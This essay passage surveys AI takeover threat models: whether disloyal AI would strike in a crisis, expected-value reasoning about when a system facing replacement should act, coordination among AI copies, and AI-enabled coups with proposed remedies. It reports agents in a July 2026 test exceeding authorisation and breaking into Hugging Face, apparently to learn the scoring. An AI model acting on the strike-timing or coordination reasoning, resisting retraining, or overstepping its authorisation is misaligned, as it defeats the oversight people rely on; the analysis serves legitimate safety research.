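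In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents exceeded their authorisation without any crisis, apparently to learn how the test was scored, so the incident is not evidence that AI systems secretly wait for a crisis before acting.

Human disloyalty can begin in the crisis itself. Christiano's account allows for something similar, since some of the AI systems he describes fail only because a crisis puts them in unfamiliar conditions. Afterwards, an investigator might struggle to tell these systems from ones that had been waiting for a crisis. Developers trying to prevent such failures could find a waiting system by searching for hidden goals, but they would have to simulate a blackout to find a system that has no such goals and would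 fail in one.

### The risks of waiting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) agrees with Christiano that an AI system weaker than the people around it would have good reason to hide its goals. But a system that expected developers to replace it might act early, even if unsure of success. An officer passed over for promotion can usually stay in the army and wait for another chance, but if a model waits, developers can retrain it to have different goals.

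Suppose a system would have a 10 percent chance of success if it acted today and a 60 percent chance in a crisis. Leaving aside anything it gains from ordinary work, it should wait only if it has more than a one-in-six chance (about 17 percent) of still being in use, with the same goals, when a crisis comes. If there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year and a 50 percent chance of replacement in any year without one, the system has just under a 10 percent chance of lasting until a crisis, so it should not wait. If the yearly chance of replacement is only 10 percent, it has about a 34 percent chance of lasting, so it should wait.

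Frequent replacement could therefore lead to earlier attempts by less capable systems. These attempts would probably be easier to stop, and they would give people the warnings that Christiano feared they might not get. A system that expected its successor to share its goals would have less reason to hurry.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) assumes that any attempt to seize control succeeds, so it does not help much with timing. In its model, a one-time cost, C, covers the resources the system uses and the damage it suffers. A system that is certain to succeed has no reason to wait for a crisis unless the crisis lowers C.

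### Does a crisis set the moment?

Human history gives limited support for expecting insiders to turn on a ruler in a crisis. No senior Iranian commander, for example, is known to have changed sides during the protests and war of 2025–26. But Christiano's claim is about AI systems that already seek influence, not about whether crises generally weaken loyalty. It concerns the first crisis from which people cannot recover, so any number of earlier crises could pass without trouble.

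This makes the claim hard to test. A test would need evidence, other than the systems' behaviour, that people could no longer recover, just as researchers have to date a ruler's weakness without using the defections as evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks for this kind of detail, including the first action, how the failures would spread and which barriers would have to fail. Christiano gave only an outline, and conceded that any precise picture of a catastrophe was bound to be very unlikely.

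Other writers put more weight on dependence than on crisis. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI system building trust until people rely on it for infrastructure, security and essential decisions. In a scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), automated systems run power, water and food distribution, and shutting them down would cause immediate collapse. If dependence is enough, AI systems could defect without waiting for a crisis. Christiano also allowed for this, imagining military leaders who find that their automated forces ignore an order and then that their emergency response fails in the same way.

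*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal essay from January 2025 by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, differs from Christiano's account. In its scenario, everyone knows before the crisis that the AI systems are disloyal, because developers regularly catch them deceiving users or trying to switch off safeguards. People keep using them anyway because they are so useful. Within a few years, war, misuse, a seizure of power by a company or country, and AI beyond anyone's control all become serious possibilities at about the same time.

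*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control to AI systems without any turning point. Ordinary incentives lead people to give up influence over the economy, culture and the state, and losing it in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. On this view, people who watched only for betrayal during an emergency would miss the danger.

### Could AI systems act together?

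An officer who wants to defect often obeys because he cannot tell what his colleagues will do, and their private discontent does not help him until it becomes common knowledge. AI systems might have the same problem. Critics of Christiano's account also point out that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so might restrain the others. The reply is that a system could still do better in a catastrophe if people would otherwise take back its influence.

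Writers on AI disagree about whether AI systems could coordinate more easily than officers. Some argue that they could, because copies of one model may share goals and programs might be able to inspect one another's code. Sceptics question whether systems with different owners would be open to such inspection. They also argue that anything that helps AI systems trust each other would help their overseers, who could read the systems' messages or pose as another AI system and ask about the plan.

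The earlier coordination game shows why copies might matter. With a reward of 2 for successful defectors and a punishment of 8 for failed ones, a regime was safe if toppling it took more than 20 percent of its officers. Identical copies in identical situations would all make the same choice. If they took this into account, each would expect 2 from defecting and 0 from obeying, so they would bring down any regime that could not survive without them. In practice, copies would receive different orders and news, so their choices would be less alike. The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated without permission, but they all came from one company and were taking part in the same evaluation.

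Many systems could also fail together without coordinating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that systems that share a model, data or instructions can make the same error, and that institutions which depend on one another can spread the damage. Using several unrelated models would offer some protection against both shared errors and conspiracy.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry more about AI systems that obey. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to help them. If AI surpassed the best human experts and could also control robots, a ruler could replace these people with systems loyal only to him. Nothing like the Romanian army's change of course in 1989 could then happen. Strikes would also be much less effective if machines could do the strikers'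 work, and the ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power.

Crises matter in this argument because they can lead people to give up control. A government at war might deploy autonomous weapons before settling whether they should obey the head of state when he breaks the law. During a pandemic or a natural disaster, a government might use emergency powers to bring AI systems into the civil service with little oversight. The coup could come years later, after the emergency has ended.

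In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson said that controlling 10 percent of an army's AI systems could be enough for a plotter if the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Most Russian forces stayed passive during Wagner's march, which gives his claim some support.

The 10 percent might also be secretly loyal to a person. Forethought describes a company executive who tells his AI systems to make each new generation secretly loyal to him, until such systems reach the military. Much like Christiano's systems, they would behave well until the moment came, but a person would choose the moment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the danger of people using AI to seize power will probably arise before the danger of AI seizing it alone, because those people would already have some power. Forethought thinks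 such a coup might succeed for a while, until systems that had only seemed loyal took power from the plotter.

The history of uprisings supports the claim that refusal matters, but refusal was never the only check on rulers. In most endgames where the army used force, the ruler fell anyway, usually because of pressure from inside the regime. Automating the army would leave that pressure in place unless the ruler also replaced his ministers and party officials. Automation would also change less in countries such as Bahrain, where human forces already shot at protesters when ordered to.

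### Objections and remedies

The most obvious objection is that no existing AI system could replace an army or a civil service. Forethought accepts that the danger depends on far more advanced AI, but argues that the rules need to be ready before it arrives. Militaries would also be cautious, and many people would insist that AI systems follow the law. Forethought answers that competition between states could overcome this caution, and that the law is often unclear when it matters most, as when two authorities both claim to be acting legally. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up".

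Forethought's main remedy is to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. Its other proposals would spread control more widely:

- Human officers would each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or large groups would need approval from several officials.
- Armies would buy from several suppliers, who would build their systems with different companies' AI.
- People would keep a simple remote off-switch that did not depend on the AI working properly.

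Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to domestic revolts. This rule would do the most to preserve the kind of refusal that past uprisings depended on.

Machines that always obey the law could also make governments too hard to remove. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. The problem is worse in an autocracy, where the ruler can write the law. Bangladesh's generals decided in August 2024 not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, but machines that followed only domestic law might have fired if that law allowed it. Most of the soldiers who abandoned rulers in past uprisings served autocrats. Forethought's analysis of remedies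 is specific to democracies, though Forethought thinks many of the principles apply more widely.

Dividing command risks war between the separate forces, as happened between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces. A plotter could also use an off-switch to disable the forces that might stop him.

A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought hopes that other powerful people would defend them, since few can be confident that they would end up in control. But they would need to act while the leader still depended on them, and each might wait for someone else to object first.
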